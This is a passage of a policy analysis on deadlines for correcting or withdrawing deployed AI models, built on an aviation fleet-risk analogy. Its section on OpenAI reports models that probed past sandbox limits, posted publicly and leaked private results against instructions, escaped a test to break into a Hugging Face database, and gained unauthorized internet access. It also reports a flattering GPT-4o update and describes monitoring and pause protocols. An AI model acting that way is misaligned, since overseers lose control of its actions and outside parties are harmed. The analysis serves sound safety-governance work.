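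The new policy relies much more on disclosure. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic will no longer stop developing a model it considers dangerous if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. That is much weaker than a duty to pause, since a company can do so without any policy.

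OpenAI made a related exception in 2025. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Both companies have a point that one developer's restraint achieves less when the same capability is available elsewhere. But two similar models can still do more harm than one, particularly if they have different weaknesses or reach different users.

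Opinions differ on whether the rewrite was an improvement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* supports the greater transparency and argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company would not keep. It notes that the new documents still depend largely on Anthropic's own reporting, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their rules. According to thezvi, the policy is a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and little in it seems likely to bind the company.

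GovAI's argument applies more strongly to the pledge to stop development, which would have required Anthropic to fall behind its rivals, than to the rule on deployed models. Returning users to an earlier version for a few weeks is a much smaller loss for a developer than giving up a whole generation of models. Anthropic could have relaxed the first commitment and kept the second.

The policy now gives outsiders a somewhat larger role. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. It also receives regular briefings. These powers make it harder for Anthropic to publish a careless assessment, but they do not include ordering a model's withdrawal.

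The August Risk Report gives its main conclusions in words. It calls the expected harm from known misalignment (goals or behavior that Anthropic did not intend) "low". It calls severe, undetected misalignment that affects the model's behavior generally "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. These phrases rank likelihoods, but two readers could reasonably give the same phrase probabilities that differ several-fold. They also make it hard to tell whether the risk has doubled since the previous report.

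Anthropic sets dates in its roadmap for research goals, not for correcting a particular model. For example, it gave itself until January 1, 2027, to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters as the outside participants in its reward program. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on October 6, 2026, with an automated system. Better testing should expose weaknesses sooner, so that developers can correct them.

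Anthropic's earlier record shows how self-imposed deadlines can shift. In 2024, the company finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It said the delay had improved the results, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation is plausible, and the three-day delay did little harm. But an airline that missed an inspection by three days could not double the inspection interval on its own authority.

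### European and Californian law

The European Commission is the only public authority among these decision-makers with explicit power over models already on the market. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold talks with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. If a provider refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

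The AI Act sets no standard period for a correction and no figure for how much risk is tolerable in the meantime. The Commission has to decide both for each model, and it relies heavily on the provider for information.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must take suitable measures if they no longer consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. These measures can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and the developer must then assess the risk again. The developer makes the first judgment about what is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself.

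The fixed deadlines in both Europe and California are for reporting incidents, so a developer could meet them all and still take months to fix its model. Under the code, a developer must send an initial report within two days if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

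Reporting also starts only after an incident, whereas a threshold is supposed to give warning beforehand. If a developer discovers a dangerous capability in a released model but sees no sign that anyone has used it, there may be no incident to report. The response would then depend on the separate duty to reassess the model.

### Four cases in which OpenAI stopped or restricted a model

The next table covers OpenAI's most relevant decisions. None of them involved withdrawing a public model because the company had found, after release, that the model exceeded a threshold.

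| Case | Reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Excessive flattery and agreement | Rollback |
| Experimental internal model, disclosed July 2026 | Actions outside its permitted environment | Pause, then limited return |
| Research model in training, September 2026 | Unauthorized internet access | 11-day halt to training and evaluation |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Possible, then confirmed, Critical cyber capability | Internal limits, then restricted release |

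### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it could also reinforce their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. By Sunday the company had concluded the behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's background instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

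People used the faulty version for about four days after its full release, with a temporary measure in place for part of that time. The rollback took one day, even though the old version was ready, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

A change in training caused the problem, and the standard tests did not catch it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good. OpenAI had no test specifically for this kind of flattery, and it later acknowledged that it should have paid more attention to the testers.

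None of the three categories in the Preparedness Framework covers flattery, so the rollback was not a response to a risk threshold. OpenAI also published no estimate of how many people the update harmed. The case shows that a developer can withdraw a popular model quickly when an acceptable earlier version exists and the fault is obvious to ordinary users. Users would be much less likely to notice that a model could help with weapons, since most would never ask it to.

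### The internal model that OpenAI paused and brought back

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its staff's use of an experimental model. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* describes the model as designed to work on its own for long periods. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an environment that isolates software from other systems. The new model often kept looking for ways around those limits.

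In one incident, the model posted material publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although its instructions allowed only the messaging service Slack. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* adds that the model published benchmark results that OpenAI had told it to keep private.

OpenAI gave "incidents like these" as the reason for the pause, not a capability threshold. It fixed the weaknesses the model had used, then resumed limited internal use. It also said it would test models on longer tasks and build monitoring that could intervene while a model was working. NDTV Profit gives neither the length of the pause nor an estimate of the harm that might have followed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the limited return was cautious enough.

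It was sensible to stop, find the weakness, fix it, and then resume on a smaller scale. But the fix closed only the known escape routes. A model that had already found several ways around its restrictions might find another, so better monitoring was at least as important as the fix.

The incident also matters for what counts as deployment, because the model's actions reached a public website even though the public never had access to the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared internal testing that harms outsiders to a new aircraft crashing on people who were not passengers. He was speaking to Transformer after a more serious incident, in which OpenAI models without their usual safeguards escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools.

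### Stopping first and investigating afterwards

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped one kind of training on its latest models intended for release.

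OpenAI then introduced a rule with a time limit. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the on-call staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

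If both steps take the full time, the activity can continue for an hour after the system first flags it, which is a long time for software that can send thousands of requests a minute. But the rule has staff show that the alarm is false before they let the model continue, so they can stop it without first proving that it is dangerous, which is an important strength.

In August, the monitoring behind this rule was mandatory for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during certain training and during evaluations with tools. For Astra, a more advanced model, it covered all use with tools. The rule did not cover the public's everyday use of older models. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered, so applying it to every ChatGPT conversation would be expensive.

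A different failure followed on September 20, when a research model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

The same report describes a "Control Room" that OpenAI has built into the systems that run its models. It can cut off further output from research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but detection and human review may take an hour before that order is given. OpenAI could therefore save more time by identifying real violations sooner than by making the cutoff faster.

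By November 18, OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including every internal use with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before its release. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train these models without live internet access. These measures should make an escape less likely, but they set no deadline for fixing a model that customers already use.

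### Astra at the Critical threshold

Astra is the clearest case of a model reaching a published threshold, although OpenAI recognized the possibility before releasing it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

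OpenAI did not yet classify Astra as Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, less access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent organizations test the model before release. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold, while some training and evaluation that met the requirements continued.

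This response was less drastic than the framework appears to require. For a Critical model, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 it had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but on August 18 it was still only planning the revision. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the capability and that its new security requirements were the missing safeguards. The second answer would be more convincing if OpenAI had published those requirements as the Critical standard before continuing to work on the model, but it wrote much of that standard while the model was already in use inside the company.

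OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on September 1 and began releasing it two days later to a limited set of organizations, before wider access. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers was to have the full cyber capabilities. The Critical label therefore determined who could use which capabilities and under what protection, but did not prevent the model's release.

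That approach may be reasonable if the restrictions work, since the same skills can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. But its safety depends on how often people can get around the refusals and whether the vetted testers keep their access secure. In its August account of the precautions, OpenAI gave no probability of serious harm with or without the safeguards. It also set no level of failure at which it would withdraw the model.

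## Whether the aviation method can be applied to AI models

OpenAI released Astra without publishing a probability that it would contribute to serious harm. If one of Astra's safeguards failed, nobody outside the company could calculate how long the model could stay in use before the risk became intolerable. Aviation authorities calculate this for aircraft from how often a defect occurs, how often it leads to an accident, and how many people die. A developer could estimate the same quantities for an AI model, although some estimates would be far less reliable than those for aircraft.

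### The fleet-risk formula for a deployed model

The table below translates the TARAM inputs into terms that fit a chatbot. All the values are invented.

| TARAM input | Counterpart for an AI model | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization × number of aircraft | Conversations per day, across all copies | 100 million |
| Frequency | Dangerous successes per conversation | 1 in a billion |
| Conditional probability | Chance that a success leads to an attack | 1 in 10,000 |
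| Fatal injury ratio × exposed occupants | Deaths per attack | 1,000 |

A dangerous success is a conversation in which someone who wants to cause harm gets help that the safeguards should have blocked. For a model that acts on its own, the developer would count tasks and unauthorized actions instead. The calculation is then:

Dangerous successes per day: 100 million ÷ 1 billion = 0.1

Attacks per day: 0.1 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00001

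Expected deaths per day: 0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.01

Time to the FAA's limit of three expected deaths: 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 days

If each attack killed a million people, the model would cause an expected ten deaths a day and reach the limit in about seven hours. The chance of an attack during those seven hours would be only 3 in a million.

A regulator could choose a different limit for AI. A limit of 30 expected deaths would allow about eight years in the first case and three days in the second.

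EASA's limit for a whole fleet, a 0.1 probability of a catastrophe, gives a very different answer. At 0.00001 attacks a day, the model would take 27 years to reach that limit, whether each attack killed a thousand people or a million. Counting accidents works for aircraft because the number of people a crash can kill is limited. An AI version would have to use deaths or some other measure of harm.

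A weakness in a model's safeguards is present in every copy from the start, like a design error in an aircraft type, so the risk estimate has to start from how often people attempt misuse. If one conversation in 10 million is a serious attempt and 1 in 100 attempts gets past the safeguards, misuse succeeds once per billion conversations. Separating the two rates is useful because the developer can test how often attempts succeed, even if it can't detect every attempt.

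The conditional probability should include only attacks that would not have happened without the model, just as TARAM counts only the extra deaths from a jammed emergency exit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate how much risk the model adds. The developer pays a red team to try to defeat its safeguards and records how long the team needs to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It then compares the risk from novices who have no access to the model with the risk from novices who have access but must spend that much time to get past the safeguards. Some would give up, so the safeguards can reduce the risk without being unbreakable.

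### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer that finds a model above one of its thresholds usually has no number to put into this formula, because most thresholds describe what a model can do rather than how much risk it poses. A model that can help design a pathogen crosses the same threshold whether ten vetted scientists use it or 100 million anonymous people do, but the risk is much greater in the second case.

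Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. They consider risk thresholds better in principle, because they make it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing the result. But they think risk estimates are still too unreliable to settle decisions, so they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

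*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes capability thresholds for often ignoring outside factors, such as who wants to misuse the model. It adds that tests can underestimate what a model can do if the testers give it less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users have.

Both papers cite aviation's certification target of one in a billion per flight hour as an example of an explicit risk limit. The FAA's limits for defects in service are a closer match for a model that people already use, because the remaining question is how quickly to correct it.

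More recent work gives risk estimates a larger role. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common thresholds for misuse based on expected harm, so that outsiders can compare companies, audit them and eventually enforce the limits. It treats automated AI research separately, which is sensible because the harm from faster AI development is hard to express as deaths per day.

Existing laws specify the size of the event for such a threshold but not the tolerable probability. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Three expected deaths could mean a 6% chance of an attack that kills 50 people or a 3-in-a-million chance of one that kills a million.

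Some developers have not set a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one provider 3% for setting a tolerance. The provider already scored its models' risks before and after safeguards, so it could have set a tolerance by naming the highest acceptable score. The evaluation recommends going further and stating the tolerance in terms such as deaths or economic damage.

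### Estimating harm without an accident record

The FAA has decades of crash data from which to calculate how many people die in each type of accident. An AI developer has almost nothing comparable for the worst harms, and the absence of attacks is weak evidence that they are unlikely. If the model in the example had run for a year without causing an attack, the FAA's formula for events that have never occurred would give:

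0.693 ÷ 365 days = 0.0019 attacks per day

This is 190 times the rate in the example, and it would use up the three-death limit in less than two days. The model would have to run for 190 years for a clean record alone to support the example's lower rate.

The developer therefore has to estimate the steps in the chain separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for cyberattacks. The researchers break each attack into steps, estimate the risk with little or no AI use, and then estimate how much AI increases it. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave a range for each estimate in a Delphi study, a structured survey of expert judgment. A computer simulation then combined the ranges by drawing many random values from them.

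The researchers also used language models to produce estimates on a larger scale, and a single expert checked these for implausible values. This check would probably miss a plausible estimate that was wrong by a factor of five. Cyberattacks are also a relatively easy subject because there are enough past incidents to check a model against, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses public incident data to do this. Nobody has a similar record of AI-assisted biological attacks.

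Ranges are still much better than a single number. In the example, the rate of dangerous successes, the chance that one leads to an attack and the number of deaths are all uncertain. Suppose experts are 90% sure that each is within a factor of ten of its central estimate, that their errors are independent, and that each input follows a lognormal distribution, which allows very high values but none below zero. The results would be:

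| | Time to three expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 300 days |
| 90% range | 6 days to 44 years |
| Using the average rate of deaths | 16 days |

The average rate is 19 times the central estimate, because the highest possible values raise the average much more than the lowest ones lower it. The FAA's limit applies to expected deaths, so the correct answer is 16 days. A developer that reported only its central estimate would give itself almost ten months instead.

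The National Academies want TARAM to produce confidence intervals and percentiles alongside its single values, and risk estimates for AI models should do the same. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. Publishing the range and the assumptions behind it would address part of that problem.

A developer can sometimes reach a decision despite a wide range. If the central estimate is a million deaths per attack, the developer has only about 16 days even at the most favorable end of the 90% range, so it would know that it couldn't wait three months for a permanent repair.

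### A rate that attackers can change

TARAM's simplest formula assumes a constant failure rate. That assumption doesn't fit attacks on AI models, because attackers share methods, and more of them may target a model once word spreads that its safeguards are weak.

In the example, 1 in 100 attempts succeeds. If someone published a jailbreak that worked half the time, the expected deaths would rise from 0.01 to 0.5 a day. If this happened on day 100, the model would already have used a third of its limit and would use the rest in four days instead of 200. If the original risk instead rose gradually, doubling every 30 days, the model would reach the limit in about 90 days.

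TARAM can handle rates that rise as parts wear out, but metal fatigue follows known patterns, whereas attackers can change their methods in response to safeguards. No standard curve predicts when someone will find a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep working after release, using social media and black markets to find new methods. The developer would also buy a jailbreak if it became cheap enough for a novice to afford. This monitoring could show that the rate had changed before anyone was hurt, though it would not predict attacks.

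A flaw shared by every copy of an AI model also causes harm in clusters. Every 737 MAX had the same flight-control software, but the sensor failures that triggered it happened on one aircraft at a time, and the two crashes were more than four months apart. A published jailbreak, by contrast, weakens every copy of a model at once. The FAA's stricter limit for preventing a second accident is of little use if the second attack is already under way when the first becomes known.

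A developer can usually correct every copy of a hosted AI model at once by making one change on its servers, whereas an airline fleet can be half repaired for months.

### Harm without a natural ceiling

A crash can kill everyone aboard and some people on the ground, so an engineer can put a reasonable upper limit on its severity. For an AI model, a small chance of a much larger disaster can account for most of the expected harm, and that disaster is the scenario experts understand least. If 99% of attacks would kill 1,000 people and 1% would kill a million, the average is 10,990 deaths per attack, and the 300 days shrink to 27.

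Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds with several pairs of likelihood and severity seem much more common than those with a single pair. Several pairs would suit AI better than the FAA's single figure, because a regulator could tolerate a moderate chance of a costly cyberattack while allowing almost no chance of an attack that kills a million people.

The aviation limits on individual risk would not help much with attacks on the public. Applied to 8 billion people, the FAA's long-term guideline of a 1 in 10 million risk of death per hour would allow 800 deaths every hour. The guideline works in aviation because the people aboard face most of the risk and can be identified. It could still be useful for harm to a model's own users, such as harm from dangerous medical advice.

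The argument that benefits justify some excess risk is also weaker for AI models, because the victims are often not the users. An airline passenger at least gets a flight in return for the risk, while someone killed in an attack aided by a model may never have used it.

EASA's lifetime allowance transfers least well to AI models, because no later period of safe use could compensate for an attack that killed millions or caused permanent damage to society. A developer may also replace a model within a year or two, and could then ask for a new allowance with every version.

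Ziosi and colleagues warn of a similar problem when companies judge each model against an earlier model or a competitor's. If each version is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the eighth successor could be more than twice as risky as the original, even though each increase looked small. A limit on harm would therefore have to cover all of a developer's models together, and preferably the whole industry.

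### Models that nobody can recall

A deadline for correcting a model is useful only if someone can carry out the correction. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes ways to restrict or withdraw a model after release but says these measures are largely unenforceable for open-source models.

For these models, the relevant aviation figure is the total uncorrected fleet risk, which assumes that nobody ever repairs the defect. The developer would have to calculate it before release. If people used the model in the example at the same rate for ten years, the expected number of deaths would be 36.5, which is 12 times the FAA's limit. The real figure could be higher, since users can remove safeguards from a model they run themselves.

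Some people argue that open models offset their danger by making society more resilient. Clymer and colleagues mention this argument but leave it outside their analysis. It could justify a release if someone could show that the defensive benefit was large enough, but not a grace period, because no correction would follow.

### The case for a bounded grace period

Withdrawing a model can hurt the people who depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a shutdown may break other companies' applications and, in some industries, cause serious economic harm or even deaths. It may also send users to competitors.

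The effect of withdrawing a model on safety depends on where the attackers go. If 40% of them moved to a model on which they succeeded three times as often, and the rest gave up, withdrawal would increase the total risk by 20%. Regulators therefore have a good reason to coordinate a response when several models share a weakness. The same risk is a poor reason for one developer to do nothing, since the company would have to show that attackers would do less harm with its model than with the alternatives.

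Developers also have milder options than withdrawing a model. O'Brien and colleagues list restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, filters on its output, and bans on high-stakes uses. In one of their hypothetical cases, criminals and political groups use software agents built on a popular model. The developer cuts the number of requests each user can make per hour but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding safeguards.

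An AI developer can ban someone who repeatedly asks for help with a weapon and leave everyone else's access unchanged. Aviation has no real equivalent of a repair that targets only dangerous users. In the system Clymer and colleagues describe, customers have to prove their identity, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name. The developer also updates the model and its filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks.

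Attackers need time, which is another argument for a short grace period. Clymer and colleagues count only efforts of more than two weeks as serious attempts at large-scale harm. If the developer restores its safeguards within a day, many of these attackers will lose access before they have what they need. But the developer can't take back answers the model has already given, so the harm may come long after the repair.

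The same paper includes a period similar to EASA's reaction time. The developer promises to reduce the risk within a month of noticing that it is rising toward the threshold. The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time the developer expects a correction to take. The developer must also show that the risk will stay below the threshold during that month, even if its safeguards suddenly stop working.

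Unlike the aviation authorities, Clymer and colleagues would have the developer act early enough that the risk never exceeds the threshold. If the risk could double in a month, a developer that needs a month to respond would have to act when the risk reached half the threshold, while one that could respond in a day could wait until it reached 98%. This rewards developers for preparing quick corrections, whereas EASA's table gives every manufacturer the same time for the same risk.

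That approach suits AI better than the aviation allowance, provided the developer notices the risk in time. It does not cover cases where someone discovers that a model has already been over the threshold for weeks. A short grace period is then easiest to defend if the possible harm is limited, the developer can measure how often the safeguards fail, and a temporary restriction is already in place.

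### The case for immediate withdrawal

Much of the reason for tolerating excess risk in aviation does not apply to a hosted AI model. If an earlier, safer version exists, the developer can restore it in hours or days, without waiting for new parts or for mechanics to install them.

Even a fast rollback may be too slow for the worst harms. In the example with a million deaths per attack, the 24 hours OpenAI took to restore the earlier GPT-4o would mean ten expected deaths, more than three times the limit. The developer would have to block access before restoring the old version.

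The earlier version may also have the flaw. O'Brien and colleagues therefore list removing previous versions as an option for developers when it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem. They also describe a case where they think complete withdrawal is appropriate. In it, attackers use a leaked model to develop ways around another company's safeguards, and they find new ones faster than the company can block them. The company considers keeping access for approved customers, but attackers could break into those accounts, so it removes its own model for everyone.

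Recalling dangerous AI models has had support since at least 2023. O'Brien and colleagues note that computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and US Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed the need for enforceable recall mechanisms at a Senate hearing that year. Anthropic's former rule on interim safeguards made withdrawal the last resort. According to Ziosi and colleagues, regulatory guidance and independent research support adding further safeguards, halting deployment or recalling a model if its risk remains unacceptable.

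Companies have withdrawn unpopular or faulty models quickly when few people depended on them. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more businesses build on them. Developers and customers can reduce that reluctance by preparing alternatives. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) recommends that firms decide in advance how inaccurate an AI service may become before they treat it as failed and switch to a fallback. A customer with a working fallback would also lose less if the developer withdrew the model for safety reasons.

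The 737 MAX shows the danger of trusting an untested temporary measure, since its repair plan relied on 99 of 100 crews responding correctly. A developer takes a similar risk if it keeps a dangerous model online because a new filter should block 99 of 100 attacks, and attackers will also search for the ones the filter misses.

Immediate restriction is therefore the better default when a model could contribute to mass deaths and the developer cannot quickly show that its safeguards work. If the danger is limited to one subject, such as biology, the developer could block that subject for everyone except vetted researchers and leave the rest of the model available. But if it can't isolate the dangerous capability, it should withdraw the model until it has evidence that the risk is acceptable. For less severe, reversible harms, such as a higher rate of small-scale fraud, a fixed period for repairs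 is reasonable.

### The parts that carry over

The most useful part of the aviation method is a cap fixed in advance, like EASA's limit for an ordinary flight. An AI version could set a maximum daily probability for an attack of a given size, and the developer would have to restrict the model immediately if it exceeded that maximum. If the cap were 1 in a million per day for attacks that could kill a million people, the model in the example would exceed it by a factor of ten.

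To set such a cap, a regulator would have to choose the types of harm, the acceptable probability of each, and how to treat uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice already calls for a safety margin to cover weak tests, later improvements in a model's abilities, and failed safeguards, but that developers often leave it out. The regulator would also need a rule for combining risks, because several risks, each just below its cap, could be unacceptable together.

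A time limit for correcting a problem can also be applied to AI models. It should start with the first credible report of the problem, since the A320 fleet probably accumulated more risk during the investigation than during the repair. The developer would have to record when it received the report, confirmed the failure, applied a temporary measure and completed the correction. As in the FAA's engine guidance, a partial fix should not restart the time limit. If attackers defeat a new filter after two days, those two days should count against the original limit.

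The repair deadline should also get shorter if the risk rises. Under FAA guidance, missing the schedule does not in itself make a repair more urgent when the failure rate is constant. Applying that rule to an AI model would be unsafe while people are actively sharing its weaknesses. The developer would have to repeat its tests throughout the repair period to see whether attacks were becoming more successful.

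A ceiling on exposure could work better for AI models than for aircraft, because a developer can measure use continuously. In the example, the ceiling would be 30 billion conversations, or 300 days at 100 million conversations a day. If use doubled, the model would reach that ceiling in 150 days. If each attack killed a million people, the ceiling would be 30 million conversations.

The number of conversations is only a rough measure of danger. If a developer cut total use by 90% but the attackers stayed, the danger would be the same. The ceiling should therefore apply to attempted misuse where the developer can detect it, and limits on access should target unverified users first. This would require better monitoring than counting conversations does, and probably more collection of personal data.

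The last part of the method is an outside decision-maker. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the FAA, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI. A company can judge the technical problem best, but it should not decide alone how much risk others must bear to keep its product available.

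The European Commission already has the power to restrict or recall a model, but it would also need independent testers and prompt access to usage data, reports of failed safeguards and the developer's risk estimates. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the company chose and paid the assessors, set the scope of their work, and sometimes could block negative findings. A regulator that relied on such audits would use the developer's own inputs to decide how much time to give the developer.
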